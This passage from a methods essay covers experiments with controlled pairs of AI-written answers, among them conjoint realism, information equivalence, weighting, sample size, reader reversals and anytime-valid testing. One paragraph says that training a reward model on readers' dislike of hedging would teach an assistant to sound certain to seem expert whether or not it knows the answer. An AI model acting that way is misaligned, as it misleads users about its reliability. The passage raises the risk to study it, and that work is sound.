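|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 words, rating 60 | 190 words, rating 64 |
| Technical | 170 words, rating 59 | 210 words, rating 63 |

Asking for jargon lowers the rating by 1 point at either length. Asking for 40 more words raises it by 4 points, so the 20 extra words in the technical versions add 2 points, and jargon itself lowers the rating by 3. The researcher can recover this effect even though the model followed its instructions imperfectly, because the researcher varied length separately and counted the words.

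The same calculation works for more attributes. Let $\Delta_j$ be the effect of instruction $j$ on ratings, $M_{jk}$ the amount by which that instruction changes attribute $k$, and $\beta_k$ the effect on ratings of one unit of attribute $k$. Then

$$\Delta_j = \sum_k M_{jk}\,\beta_k$$

In the example, the instruction to use jargon gives $-1 = \beta_{\text{jargon}} + 20\,\beta_{\text{word}}$ and the instruction about length gives $4 = 40\,\beta_{\text{word}}$, so $\beta_{\text{word}} = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\text{jargon}} = -3$. The researcher needs at least as many instructions as there are attributes that matter, and the instructions must change those attributes in different proportions. The equations also hold only if the effects are additive, which the researcher can partly check by comparing the effect of jargon in short and long texts.

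An attribute that nobody measures still causes bias. If technical versions also sound colder and the researcher records only jargon and length, the effect of coldness ends up in the estimate for jargon.

Adjusting for perceived attributes is risky because a compliment can make the same facts seem more accurate. Subtracting the value of that apparent accuracy would remove part of the effect of flattery. It is therefore safer to use counts in the equations where possible, and to use readers' ratings mainly to find versions that went wrong.

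Those ratings could reveal that a combination is missing. When Cho and colleagues asked a model to be both concise and expert, its answers looked no more concise than its ordinary ones. In a factorial set with these two attributes, readers would therefore see only three of the four intended kinds of text. The researcher could try another model or a human editor, or report the effect of conciseness only for answers without the expert tone.

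Each binary attribute doubles the number of versions, so ten attributes would require 1,024 versions of every base text. Conjoint researchers have shown that it isn't necessary to write them all. A computer can draw a few combinations at random for each base text, and the estimates of the instructions' average effects will still be unbiased.

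## When do unrealistic texts give misleading answers?

Choosing attributes at random will eventually produce a combination that nobody would write, such as a confident answer full of disclaimers. Researchers need such combinations because they can't separate the effect of disclaimers from the effect of a tentative tone if disclaimers appear only in tentative answers. But the more an experiment separates attributes that normally go together, the less its texts resemble the ones people read.

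Unrealistic texts can mislead researchers in three ways. Readers may judge a text differently because it is odd. They may infer things that the text doesn't state, for example that a writer who hedges knows little about the subject. And the average effect may depend on combinations of features that rarely occur outside the experiment.

### Do odd combinations distort people's judgments?

Marketing researchers have worried about unrealistic product profiles since at least the 1970s. If price varies independently of quality, some profiles describe excellent products at bargain prices, and people may suspect a hidden flaw or stop taking the task seriously.

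Green, Helsen and Shandler (1988), in *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations*, tested this with descriptions of student apartments. They randomly divided 120 business students into three groups of 40, and each student rated 32 apartments from 0 to 100. In the first group, rent varied independently of the other six attributes, so a clean, safe and quiet apartment could be very cheap. In the second, better apartments cost more. The same was true in the third, but no apartment was at least as good as another on all six attributes and better on one. All the students then ranked and rated 16 new, realistic apartments in sets of four, and the researchers used each student's first ratings to predict these later judgments.

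| | Independent rent | Realistic rent | Realistic rent, no clearly better apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual ratings | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Typical error, in rating points | 21.5 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| First choices predicted correctly, out of 4 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.73 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the unrealistic apartments did slightly better on two of the three measures. But the groups were small, and the predictions were poor in all of them (guessing would get one in four first choices right). The experiment provides no evidence that unrealistic profiles do harm, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

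Realism also prevented Green and colleagues from estimating the effect of rent, because rent followed exactly from the other attributes in the two realistic groups. The same lack of overlap makes ordinary preference data hard to interpret.

In *Conjoint Analysis on Objects with Environmentally Correlated Attributes*, Moore and Holbrook (1990) ran three experiments comparing profiles with uncorrelated attributes to profiles with correlated ones, on both perceived realism and predictive power. They concluded that correlated attributes "may pose fewer problems in practice than in theory". However, attributes were less strongly correlated in even the more realistic profiles than in real products, so the experiments don't show how fully realistic profiles would have performed.

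Researchers can also leave out the least realistic combinations of attributes. Steckel, DeSarbo and Mahajan (1991), in *On the Creation of Acceptable Conjoint Analysis Experimental Designs*, give the example of a study of cars with five attributes: fuel economy, price, top speed, length and number of seats. A standard set of 18 profiles has no correlations among the attributes, but five of the cars are implausible, such as one that reaches 155 miles per hour and gets 40 miles per gallon. Steckel and colleagues measure how well a set separates the attributes with the determinant of the attributes' correlation matrix, which is 1 if the attributes are all uncorrelated and 0 if one of them follows exactly from the others.

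Deleting the five cars lowers the determinant to 0.45. Steckel and colleagues' algorithm instead starts with a random set of plausible cars, replaces one or two at a time whenever this raises the determinant, and repeats this from several other random sets. It found a set of 18 plausible cars with a determinant of 0.99.

The method assumes that attributes don't interact. With no fast, economical cars in the data, any claim about the effect of speed in an economical car is an extrapolation. Using the same algorithm to exclude confident answers full of disclaimers from a factorial set of rewrites would be a mistake if the question is how disclaimers affect confident answers.

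People may also adapt to an unrealistic experiment during it. Collins-Dodd and Huber (2015), in *Using Uncorrelated Conjoint Choice Designs in a World of Correlated Beliefs*, note that shoppers use brand names to infer quality and price. Shoppers may gradually stop doing this in an experiment where brand and quality are unrelated, although Collins-Dodd and Huber say the evidence is mixed on whether such experiments mispredict real choices. Similarly, readers who see many answers in which confidence is unrelated to accuracy could stop treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. If so, the effect of confidence would shrink from one round to the next, which a researcher can check.

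Bansak and Jenke (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on odd profiles in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*. They tracked people's eye movements in preregistered experiments that included incongruent profiles, such as a Democrat who opposes abortion rights, and nonsensical ones, such as a doctor who never went beyond high school. They found that these profiles had only small and inconsistent effects on what people looked at and what they chose, although confused participants might have studied the profiles longer, skipped the contradictory attributes or put less effort into the whole task. They suggest that people mostly weigh each attribute separately, so a contradiction between two of them hardly matters.

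That explanation is a reason for caution about texts. People tend to compare profiles in a table one row at a time, but they can't judge a paragraph's confidence without also reading its disclaimers. A contradiction that is easy to ignore in a table may make a paragraph seem careless or insincere. Researchers who use generated texts could test this by having a separate group of readers rate how believable each version is, then checking whether the target attribute has a different effect in the less believable ones.

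The rewriting model may also reduce the contradiction, as a model did when Cho and colleagues asked it to be both concise and expert. The experiment then contains fewer odd texts than the researcher planned.

### What do readers infer from the changed attribute?

A perfectly natural text can still mislead a researcher if the target attribute changes what readers believe about something else. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, use the term information equivalence for the condition that rules this out: changing one described attribute must not change what readers believe about undescribed ones. If $K_i(w)$ stands for reader $i$'s beliefs about everything the text leaves unstated, after reading the version with ($w=1$) or without ($w=0$) the target attribute, the condition is

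$$K_i(1) = K_i(0) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

Information equivalence is different from the absence of off-target changes. Off-target changes are differences in the text, but information equivalence depends on what the reader infers from it, so even a perfect counterfactual pair can violate information equivalence.

Dafoe and colleagues expect violations to be common. They assume that readers know roughly which attributes go together in the world and update their beliefs accordingly. Democracies tend to be rich, for example, so people who read that a country is a democracy will think it is more likely to be rich, even if the experimenter has made democracy and wealth independent in the descriptions. The likely confounders in an experiment are therefore the same as in observational research. In Dafoe and colleagues' review, researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14%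 of the survey experiments that used scenarios.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies on 3,080 Americans in July 2015. Participants read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. The basic version said little about the country beyond whether it was a democracy. The first remedy added details about its alliances, trade and military strength. The second, which they call an embedded natural experiment, described an event that decided the type of government almost by chance. An officer shot the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president survived and democracy continued, or the president died and the army took power. The third remedy, given to some participants in each version, was an instruction to treat the situation as general rather than about a specific country.

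To detect violations, the researchers used placebo tests, which check for effects that should not exist. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, main religion and alliance with the United States. Today's government can't have changed these facts, so the answers should have been the same for democracies and dictatorships.

| Version | Difference in beliefs between the democracy and the dictatorship |
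|---|---|
| Basic | Significant for all ten attributes, in the direction that the real world would suggest |
| Added details | Smaller for the specified attributes and closely related ones; still large for region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
| Assassination attempt | Much smaller for most attributes, including ones that the added details specified |

The instruction to think of the situation as general did not help. Still, people were less willing to use force against a democracy in all three versions, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the assassination attempt. False beliefs about the country therefore don't seem to have produced the result, although the comparison is imperfect because that version was also about a more fragile kind of democracy.

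The remedies worked less well elsewhere. In an experiment on whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion, Dafoe and colleagues had a lottery decide who got a childcare place. This reduced but did not eliminate differences in beliefs about the employer. People who won may have assumed there were many places, and people who lost that there were few. In another experiment, on support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya, information about the applicant's quality as a worker reduced differences in beliefs about work history and criminal record. Participants still differed in their beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

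Adding details can also strengthen the inferences they are meant to prevent. Specifying that the nuclear country is in the Middle East, for example, would make readers associate democracy with religion more strongly, because the two are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole. Every added detail also makes the scenario harder to believe, a limit that Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal cases. Adding details to prevent unwanted inferences can therefore produce the odd profiles that marketing researchers were trying to avoid.

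### Does lower perceived competence belong to the effect of hedging?

Hedging shows how much inferences can matter. Suppose readers think that half of all writers on a subject are experts, and that experts hedge in a quarter of their answers while other people hedge in three quarters of theirs. Readers will then give a hedged answer a 25% chance of coming from an expert and an unhedged answer a 75% chance. Suppose also that certainty about the writer's expertise would add 10 points to a rating, and that readers like candour enough to add 2 points for the hedges themselves. Hedging then changes the average rating by

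$$2 + 10 \times (0.25 - 0.75) = -3$$

A perfect counterfactual pair would give −3 and satisfy all of Fong and Grimmer's assumptions, which concern the attributes in the text, not what readers conclude from them. But it would be wrong to interpret −3 as a dislike of candour.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between the effect of giving people information and the effect of changing one belief while holding others fixed. Only the second requires information equivalence. A developer who wants to know how users will react if an assistant hedges more should use the first effect, −3, because users will draw the same conclusions about competence as the participants did. A psychologist who asks whether people value candour needs the effect with beliefs about competence held fixed, which is +2.

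The choice is harder for someone training a reward model. Rewarding answers in line with the −3 would teach the assistant to sound certain to seem expert, whether or not it knew the answer. The developer may therefore want to leave the inference out, even though it affects how people respond.

The inference may also change over time. Readers in the example distrust hedging because they associate it with people who know less. If they started using an assistant that hedged equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have less reason to infer this, and the effect could move from −3 towards +2.

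The +2 would be difficult to estimate directly. Telling readers to ignore the author would probably work no better than telling them to think of a country in general terms. Telling them that a coin flip determined whether the hedges were added should stop them from drawing conclusions about expertise, but it would also make the hedges meaningless, because readers can't appreciate a writer's candour about uncertainty if they know that the writer expressed none.

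A more promising approach is to give both versions the same author, with the same stated qualifications. Readers may still think the expert is unsure about this question, but a hedge is supposed to tell them that. The researcher can run a placebo test by asking readers about something the wording can't have changed, such as how many years the author has worked in the field. If readers of the hedged version give lower answers, the stated qualifications have not fully stopped them from judging the author's expertise by the wording.

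### Averages over texts that rarely occur

Even if readers judge every text naturally, an experiment can average their judgments over the wrong texts. The AMCE depends on how common each combination of the other attributes is. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recommended making all combinations equally common unless there is a strong reason not to. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of conjoint studies used equally common combinations. The paper calls the result the uniform AMCE, as opposed to the population AMCE, which weights each combination by how often it occurs in the population of interest.

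If $\tau(b)$ is the effect of the target attribute when the other attributes have the combination $b$, the difference between the two can be written in simplified form as

$$\text{population AMCE} - \text{uniform AMCE} = \sum_b \tau(b)\,\big[P^{*}(b) - P^{U}(b)\big]$$

where $P^{*}$ is the realistic distribution and $P^{U}$ the uniform one. The two averages are equal if the effect is the same for every combination. They can differ greatly if the effect varies and the experiment overrepresents combinations in which it is unusual.

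Suppose disclaimers raise a tentative answer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, because they seem honest, but lower a confident answer's chance by 10 points, because they contradict its tone. Suppose also that 80% of an assistant's answers are tentative.

| | Effect of disclaimers, in points | Share in the experiment | Share in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative answers | +5 | 50% | 80% |
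| Confident answers | −10 | 50% | 20% |
| Average effect | | −2.5 | +2 |

A researcher who gives both tones equal weight would advise against disclaimers, even though they help on average in the answers the assistant actually gives. A developer deciding whether to delete existing disclaimers needs different weights again, because confident answers rarely have any. If only 4% of the answers with disclaimers are confident, the disclaimers raise those answers' chances of being preferred by an average of 4.4 points, so deleting them would be a mistake.

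De la Cuesta and colleagues found a similar reversal in Ono and Burden's experiment on the gender of political candidates. Two thirds of the imaginary Republicans in that experiment were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in the actual Congress used for comparison. With uniform weights, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. With the attributes of real Republican legislators, it lowered that chance by 1.98 points, and with those of real Democrats, it raised it by 5.69 points. This may help explain why Ham and colleagues found that gender mattered in these races even though its average effect was close to zero.

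The estimates of −1.98 and +5.69 have 95% intervals that exclude zero, but they come from simulated experiments. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original choices, treated it as true, and simulated what new experiments with realistic candidates would find. They also reweighted the original data directly, which gave −2.87 points with Republican attributes and +2.84 with Democratic ones for congressional and presidential candidates together. Both intervals included zero. The reversal is plausible, but the original experiment had too few realistic candidates to establish it.

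Weights had a clearer effect in their second example, Peterson's experiment on whether voters choose candidates from their own party. Belonging to the voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points when each of the other attributes appeared 20% of the time, and by about 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Direct reweighting gave almost the same figures as simulation. Neither frequency is correct, so it makes sense to report both results. The same applies to a study of an assistant whose future answers nobody can predict.

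It is better to build realistic weights into the experiment than to add them afterwards, because reweighting loses precision when the two distributions are far apart. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Draw whole profiles from the realistic distribution. This requires data on how often every combination occurs.
- Draw each attribute separately, at its realistic frequency. This requires less data, but it gives the right average only if no three attributes interact.
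- Draw the target attribute with equal probabilities and all the other attributes together from their realistic distribution. This suits researchers who care mainly about one attribute.

Counterfactual pairs can easily follow the last of these designs. If a researcher takes a random sample of an assistant's real answers and writes each one with and without disclaimers, the other attributes occur as often as they do in real use, and the researcher doesn't have to list them or count their combinations. In a factorial set of rewrites, the attributes being varied no longer occur at their real rates, though the researcher can correct for this by weighting.

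Even with realistic weights, some texts will be unrealistic. The sample will contain some confident answers without disclaimers, and adding disclaimers to them produces the strange texts described at the start of this section. These texts now get only as much weight as confident answers have in practice. But if readers find them bizarre, the estimated effect of adding disclaimers to confident answers could still be wrong.

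### Do choices in surveys match choices in life?

The best test of an artificial experiment is to compare its results with what people do when the choice is real. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) makes this comparison using citizenship votes in Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret votes on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, so the researchers knew almost exactly what information the voters had.

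In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same towns. Each participant judged imaginary applicants with randomly chosen values of seven attributes, including country of origin, education and language skills. The survey presented the applicants in several formats, and the researchers compared 21 estimated effects from each format with those in the real votes. The differences below are in percentage points.

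| Format | Average difference from the real votes | Largest difference | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | |
| The same, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | |

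The average differences make the weaker formats look more accurate than they were. Most attributes hardly mattered in the real votes, so an experiment that found no effects at all would also have been close on most of them. Origin was the exception, with applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table with two applicants reproduced this penalty almost exactly, while the single paragraph showed no clear effect of origin.

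This is surprising, because the single paragraph most resembled the leaflets that voters had read. Hainmueller and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People who saw two applicants spent about 60% more time on their decisions and were less likely to accept everyone. Accepting everyone pushes every estimated effect towards zero. Getting people to pay attention seems to have mattered more than copying the look of the real choice.

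This is an argument for showing readers two answers at once in studies of generated text. Fong and Grimmer prefer to show each reader only one text, which prevents one version from influencing how the reader judges the other but may also lead to less careful judgments. The Swiss comparison doesn't show which problem is worse for a counterfactual pair, because its two applicants usually differed in several attributes, not just one.

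The successful format also drew applicants' attributes at random, so an experiment can recover real effects even with artificial combinations. But the results may also depend on who takes part. University students and staff who saw the same format as one of the main groups showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. If their views differed from the voters', as they may have, improving the profiles would not have helped.

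*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), however, reports that conjoint experiments can exaggerate effects and even get their direction or relative importance wrong, although some attributes have consistent effects in experiments and in real decisions. Even the best format in the Swiss study predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. An experiment can therefore correctly estimate how much an attribute changes people's decisions and still be wrong about how often they say yes.

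## How many texts and readers does an estimate need?

A study with realistic texts and flawless pairs can still mislead if it is too small. Suppose 100 readers each compare a different pair of answers, one hedged and one not, and half of them choose the hedged version. The 95% interval around that share is

$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.50 \pm 0.098$$

This result is compatible with both an even split and 59% of readers preferring hedges. A positive finding would hardly be more useful, because if the true share is 52%, only a result near 60% would be statistically significant in the right direction. That would exaggerate the margin over an even split about fivefold.

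Researchers choose a sample size by calculating statistical power, which Rainey defines as the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis if it is incorrect. Here the null hypothesis is an even split. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 55%, a study needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent judgments. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Detecting a preference half as strong takes four times as many judgments.

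### Why more readers can't replace more texts

Judgments of the same pair are correlated. A hedge may sound thoughtful in one answer and evasive in another, so two readers of the same pair will agree more often than two readers of different pairs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two readers' choices on the same pair, and $m$ the number of judgments per pair. According to *Sampling I*, a set of teaching notes on survey samples, this clustering multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, so the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$, detecting 55% takes the following.

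| Judgments per pair | Judgments needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 417 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 30 | 7,600 | 253 |

The last column never falls below about 235 (780 × 0.3), so with fewer pairs than that, no number of readers gives 80% power.

A correlation of 0.3 means that the share of readers who prefer the hedged version has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across pairs. In general, the minimum number of pairs is roughly

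$$7.85 \times \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the effect across pairs}}{\text{average effect}}\right)^2$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$. Off-target changes that cancel on average still increase that standard deviation, so careless rewriting raises the number of pairs needed.

Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973 that experiments on language usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but treat their words as the only ones that exist. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, criticized studies that use particular photographs to represent a whole social group for the same reason. Treating texts as a random factor means regarding them as a sample from a larger population, as researchers already do with readers. The standard error then accounts for how much the result might change with different texts.

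Ignoring this can make an interval far too narrow. Suppose 1,000 people judge a single pair drawn from the population above. The usual interval, about 3 percentage points either way, reflects only the uncertainty about that one pair, so it would contain the average preference across pairs less than one time in ten.

Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few texts also threatens construct validity. For example, a study whose only hedge is "it could be argued that" may measure reactions to that phrase rather than to hedging in general.

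Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, propose a remedy for political experiments: list the topics a study could have used, draw 25 to 50 at random, and run the experiment on all of them. They recommend adding 20% to 50% more respondents than a study of one topic would have. Their analysis gives each topic $j$ its own effect $\delta_j$ and assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution,

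$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \delta_j T_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \delta_j \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s response on topic $j$, $\alpha_j$ the average response without the treatment, $T_{ij}$ marks whether the person got the treatment, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The model estimates both the typical effect $\mu$ and how much the effect varies, $\sigma$. For experiments that tell people which party supports a policy, they put the typical effect at 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

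Fifty topics are plenty in that case because the effect is larger than its variation. By the formula above, even four could be enough with unlimited respondents. In the hedging example, the average effect is 5 points and the standard deviation is 27, so following the same advice would leave the study badly underpowered. A pilot study can estimate the ratio of the average effect to its standard deviation.

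The number of readers who should judge each pair depends on what a pair costs. If a pair costs $c$ times as much as a judgment, the cheapest design uses about $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ judgments per pair. For human-edited pairs that cost ten times as much as a judgment, the formula gives about five. Machine-written pairs cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to show each one to more than one reader, unless someone has to check every pair by hand.

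Judgments of several pairs by the same reader have the same kind of dependence, since one person may like hedges in every pair. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers designs and statistical power for studies that sample both people and stimuli.

Having each reader rate both versions can also save a lot of money. Suppose readers rate answers from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and hedging lowers ratings by 3 points. If each reader rates one version, the study needs about 1,400 readers. If each reader rates both versions of a pair and the two ratings correlate at 0.6, about 280 are enough. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) varied the design of six classic political science experiments with 13,163 people and concluded that repeated measures are better for most survey experiments (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most)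 Experimental Survey Research Applications*). But an earlier rating can influence a later one, and this may be a bigger problem here because two versions of one answer are easier to compare than most survey questions.

### Readers who reverse their answers

People sometimes choose the text they like less, through a slip or a lapse of attention. If one reader in five reverses the answer at random, a true preference of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. More generally, if $p$ is the true share and $\tau$ the chance of a reversal,

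$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-\tau) + (1-p)\tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - \tau}{1-2\tau}$$

Reversals pull every share towards 50% and shrink every AMCE to $1-2\tau$ times its true value. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, because a larger study only estimates the biased values more precisely.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, estimate $\tau$ by asking people the same question twice. They reran eight published conjoint experiments and, after five choices, repeated the first one with the two profiles in swapped positions. People gave the same answer between 73% and 81% of the time, depending on the study. Two answers match if neither or both are reversals, so the share of matching answers is $A = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$, which gives

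$$1 - 2\tau = \sqrt{2A-1}$$

At the average agreement of 77%, $\tau$ is about 0.13, and the published effects are about a quarter too small. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a software package for the method, requires only one repeated task.

The correction makes an estimate larger but no easier to detect, because the standard error grows by at least the same factor. The power calculation therefore has to account for reversals, which divide the required number of judgments by $2A-1$, doubling it at 75% agreement.

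The method assumes that each reader has a definite preference, that the two answers are independent given that preference, and that the chance of a reversal is unrelated to which option the reader prefers. Clayton and colleagues support the last assumption with an experiment on 48 combinations of news headlines and sources. Some combinations produced more agreement than others, but the differences mostly did not recur in a second sample.

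I find the other two harder to accept for counterfactual pairs.

None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing the repeated question, but those surveys mostly showed tables of attributes. A reader may well remember an odd paragraph and repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, which would make the estimate of $\tau$ too small.

Indifference is a more serious problem, because the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. Suppose 30% of readers prefer the hedged version, 20% prefer the other, and half have no preference and choose at random. Nobody makes a mistake, and the hedged version gets 55% of the choices. Agreement between readers' first and repeated answers is 75%, since the indifferent readers match their earlier answer half the time. The correction raises the 55% to 57%, which matches neither the hedged version's actual share of choices (55%) nor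 its share among readers with a preference (60%).

Letting readers declare a tie would reveal the 30%, 20% and 50% directly. It would also halve the number of judgments needed, to about 390, because coin tosses would no longer add noise. But people with a weak preference may choose the tie to save effort, and Clayton and colleagues' correction covers only forced choices between two options.

Comparisons between groups of readers need the most care, because some groups are less consistent than others. In these studies, younger, non-white and male participants were often less consistent. A group that reverses more answers will seem to care less about everything. Across 1,870 differences in AMCEs between groups, the correction enlarged 82%, reduced 12% and reversed the sign of 5%. In one experiment, men and women seemed to differ by 4 percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously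 entered without authorization. After the correction, the difference was half a point.

### Position, fatigue and guessing the purpose

Some readers favour whichever text comes first. If 10% of readers always do so and the hedged version always comes first, a true 55% preference for the hedged version is measured as 59.5%. Randomising the order instead gives 54.5%, slightly below the true figure. If the positions are also swapped when the question is repeated, these readers contradict themselves every time, and the correction brings the estimate back to almost exactly 55%.

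Fatigue is probably a bigger problem with texts than with the tables used in conjoint surveys. Clayton and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding attributes and tasks to a conjoint survey made it only slightly more mentally tiring. But ten pairs of 150-word answers contain 3,000 words, and a tired reader may skim for length or formatting. Showing each reader the pairs in a different random order keeps fatigue from affecting some pairs more than others, and comparing early choices with late ones shows whether fatigue changed the effect.

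Readers may also work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer in ways that support it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five well-known experimental designs with over 12,000 people and telling some of them the hypothesis in advance. Of those not told, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list. Telling people made them more likely to pick it, but didn't make the results more favourable to the hypothesis.

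They then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus had no detectable effect, apparently because most people don't pay enough attention to give the answers researchers want.

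This is reassuring for large effects. As a worst case, Mummolo and Peterson calculate that people who guess the purpose could inflate an effect by 2 to 3 points, from about 18 to 21. The same inflation would account for about half of a 5-point preference for hedging. One of their experiments used a choice between two items, but the items differed in both headline and source, which hides the purpose better than a counterfactual pair does. Mixing in pairs that differ in other ways would help hide it.

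### Many attributes and many looks at the data

A researcher who tests ten attributes that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005. Keeping 80% power at that threshold requires about 70% more judgments. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false. This method suits a search for promising attributes, which a later study can then test on new texts.

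Checking the results repeatedly during data collection causes the same problem. Molitor and colleagues simulated a conjoint experiment in which no attribute had any effect and tested one attribute after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test gave a significant result at least once in about 35% of the simulations.

Their anytime-valid method, published in October 2026, allows researchers to look as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. It replaces the p-value with a running measure of evidence, $E$, which behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. Similarly, if the attribute has no effect, $E$ has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In large samples,

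$$E \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+G}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{G}{\lambda+G}\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of respondents so far, $t$ the estimate divided by its standard error, and $\lambda$ a constant that makes the method most precise at a chosen sample size. The researcher has to fix $\lambda$ before looking at any data.

At the sample size for which $\lambda$ is set, anytime-valid intervals are about 55% wider than ordinary ones, because $t$ has to reach about 3.0 instead of 1.96. In an 18,021-respondent experiment about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and anytime-valid ones did for 20. But some effects needed far fewer respondents. The evidence on applicants' reasons for migrating crossed the threshold after about 400.

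Early stopping saves the most when the researcher has underestimated the effect. In simulations, it saved over 20% of the sample on average when the effect was 25% larger than planned, and close to 65% when the effect was twice as large as planned. If the effect is no larger than expected, the researcher may need almost twice the usual sample to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

The method also treats respondents as the independent units, so if thousands of readers judge the same 50 pairs, its guarantee applies only to those pairs. To generalise to other texts, the researcher has to add new pairs as well as new readers.

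### A study of hedging

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer an assistant's answers with or without hedges, and considers 55% the smallest preference worth detecting. The study starts with a random sample of the assistant's real answers. A model writes a hedged and an unhedged version of each answer, keeping their lengths similar and varying the hedging phrases. A separate group of readers checks the pairs.

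Each group of three readers judges its own five pairs, which no one else sees. The groups are then independent of each other, and any dependence between texts or between readers stays within a group, so the analysis can use ordinary standard errors clustered by group. Suppose a pilot finds correlations of 0.3 between readers of the same pair and 0.05 between one reader's choices on different pairs, with 77% agreement on repeated questions.

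| | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| Independent judgments without reversals | 785 |
| With 77% agreement: divide by 0.54 | 1,450 |
| With three readers per pair and five pairs per reader: multiply by 1.8 | 2,620 |

The 1.8 is 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05. Rounding up gives 175 groups, for a total of 525 readers, 875 pairs and 2,625 judgments.

Each reader also sees three pairs that differ in something other than hedging, then the first hedging pair again with the positions swapped. At 150 words per answer, the nine choices take about 11 minutes to read. Readers must choose one version each time and then say whether they had a preference, which keeps the correction usable and shows how many were indifferent. The preference for hedging is the only main outcome. Any tests of perceived accuracy or warmth are corrected for multiple testing.

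Suppose readers choose the hedged version 1,410 times, or 53.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 51.1% to 56.3%. Correcting for reversals raises the estimate to about 55%, with an interval from roughly 51.5% to 58.5%, or slightly wider after allowing for uncertainty about the agreement rate. If many readers say they had no preference, the developer should report the uncorrected figure alongside the share of readers who said so.

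The developer could instead add groups one at a time and use the anytime-valid method. If the true preference were 60%, the study would typically stop after about 60 groups rather than 175. If it were 55%, the developer should budget for up to about 335 groups.

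## What have controlled pairs shown about people, and do models agree with them?

The hedging study in the last section is hypothetical, but several teams have shown readers AI-written texts meant to differ in one attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

### Five attributes, 100 pairs each

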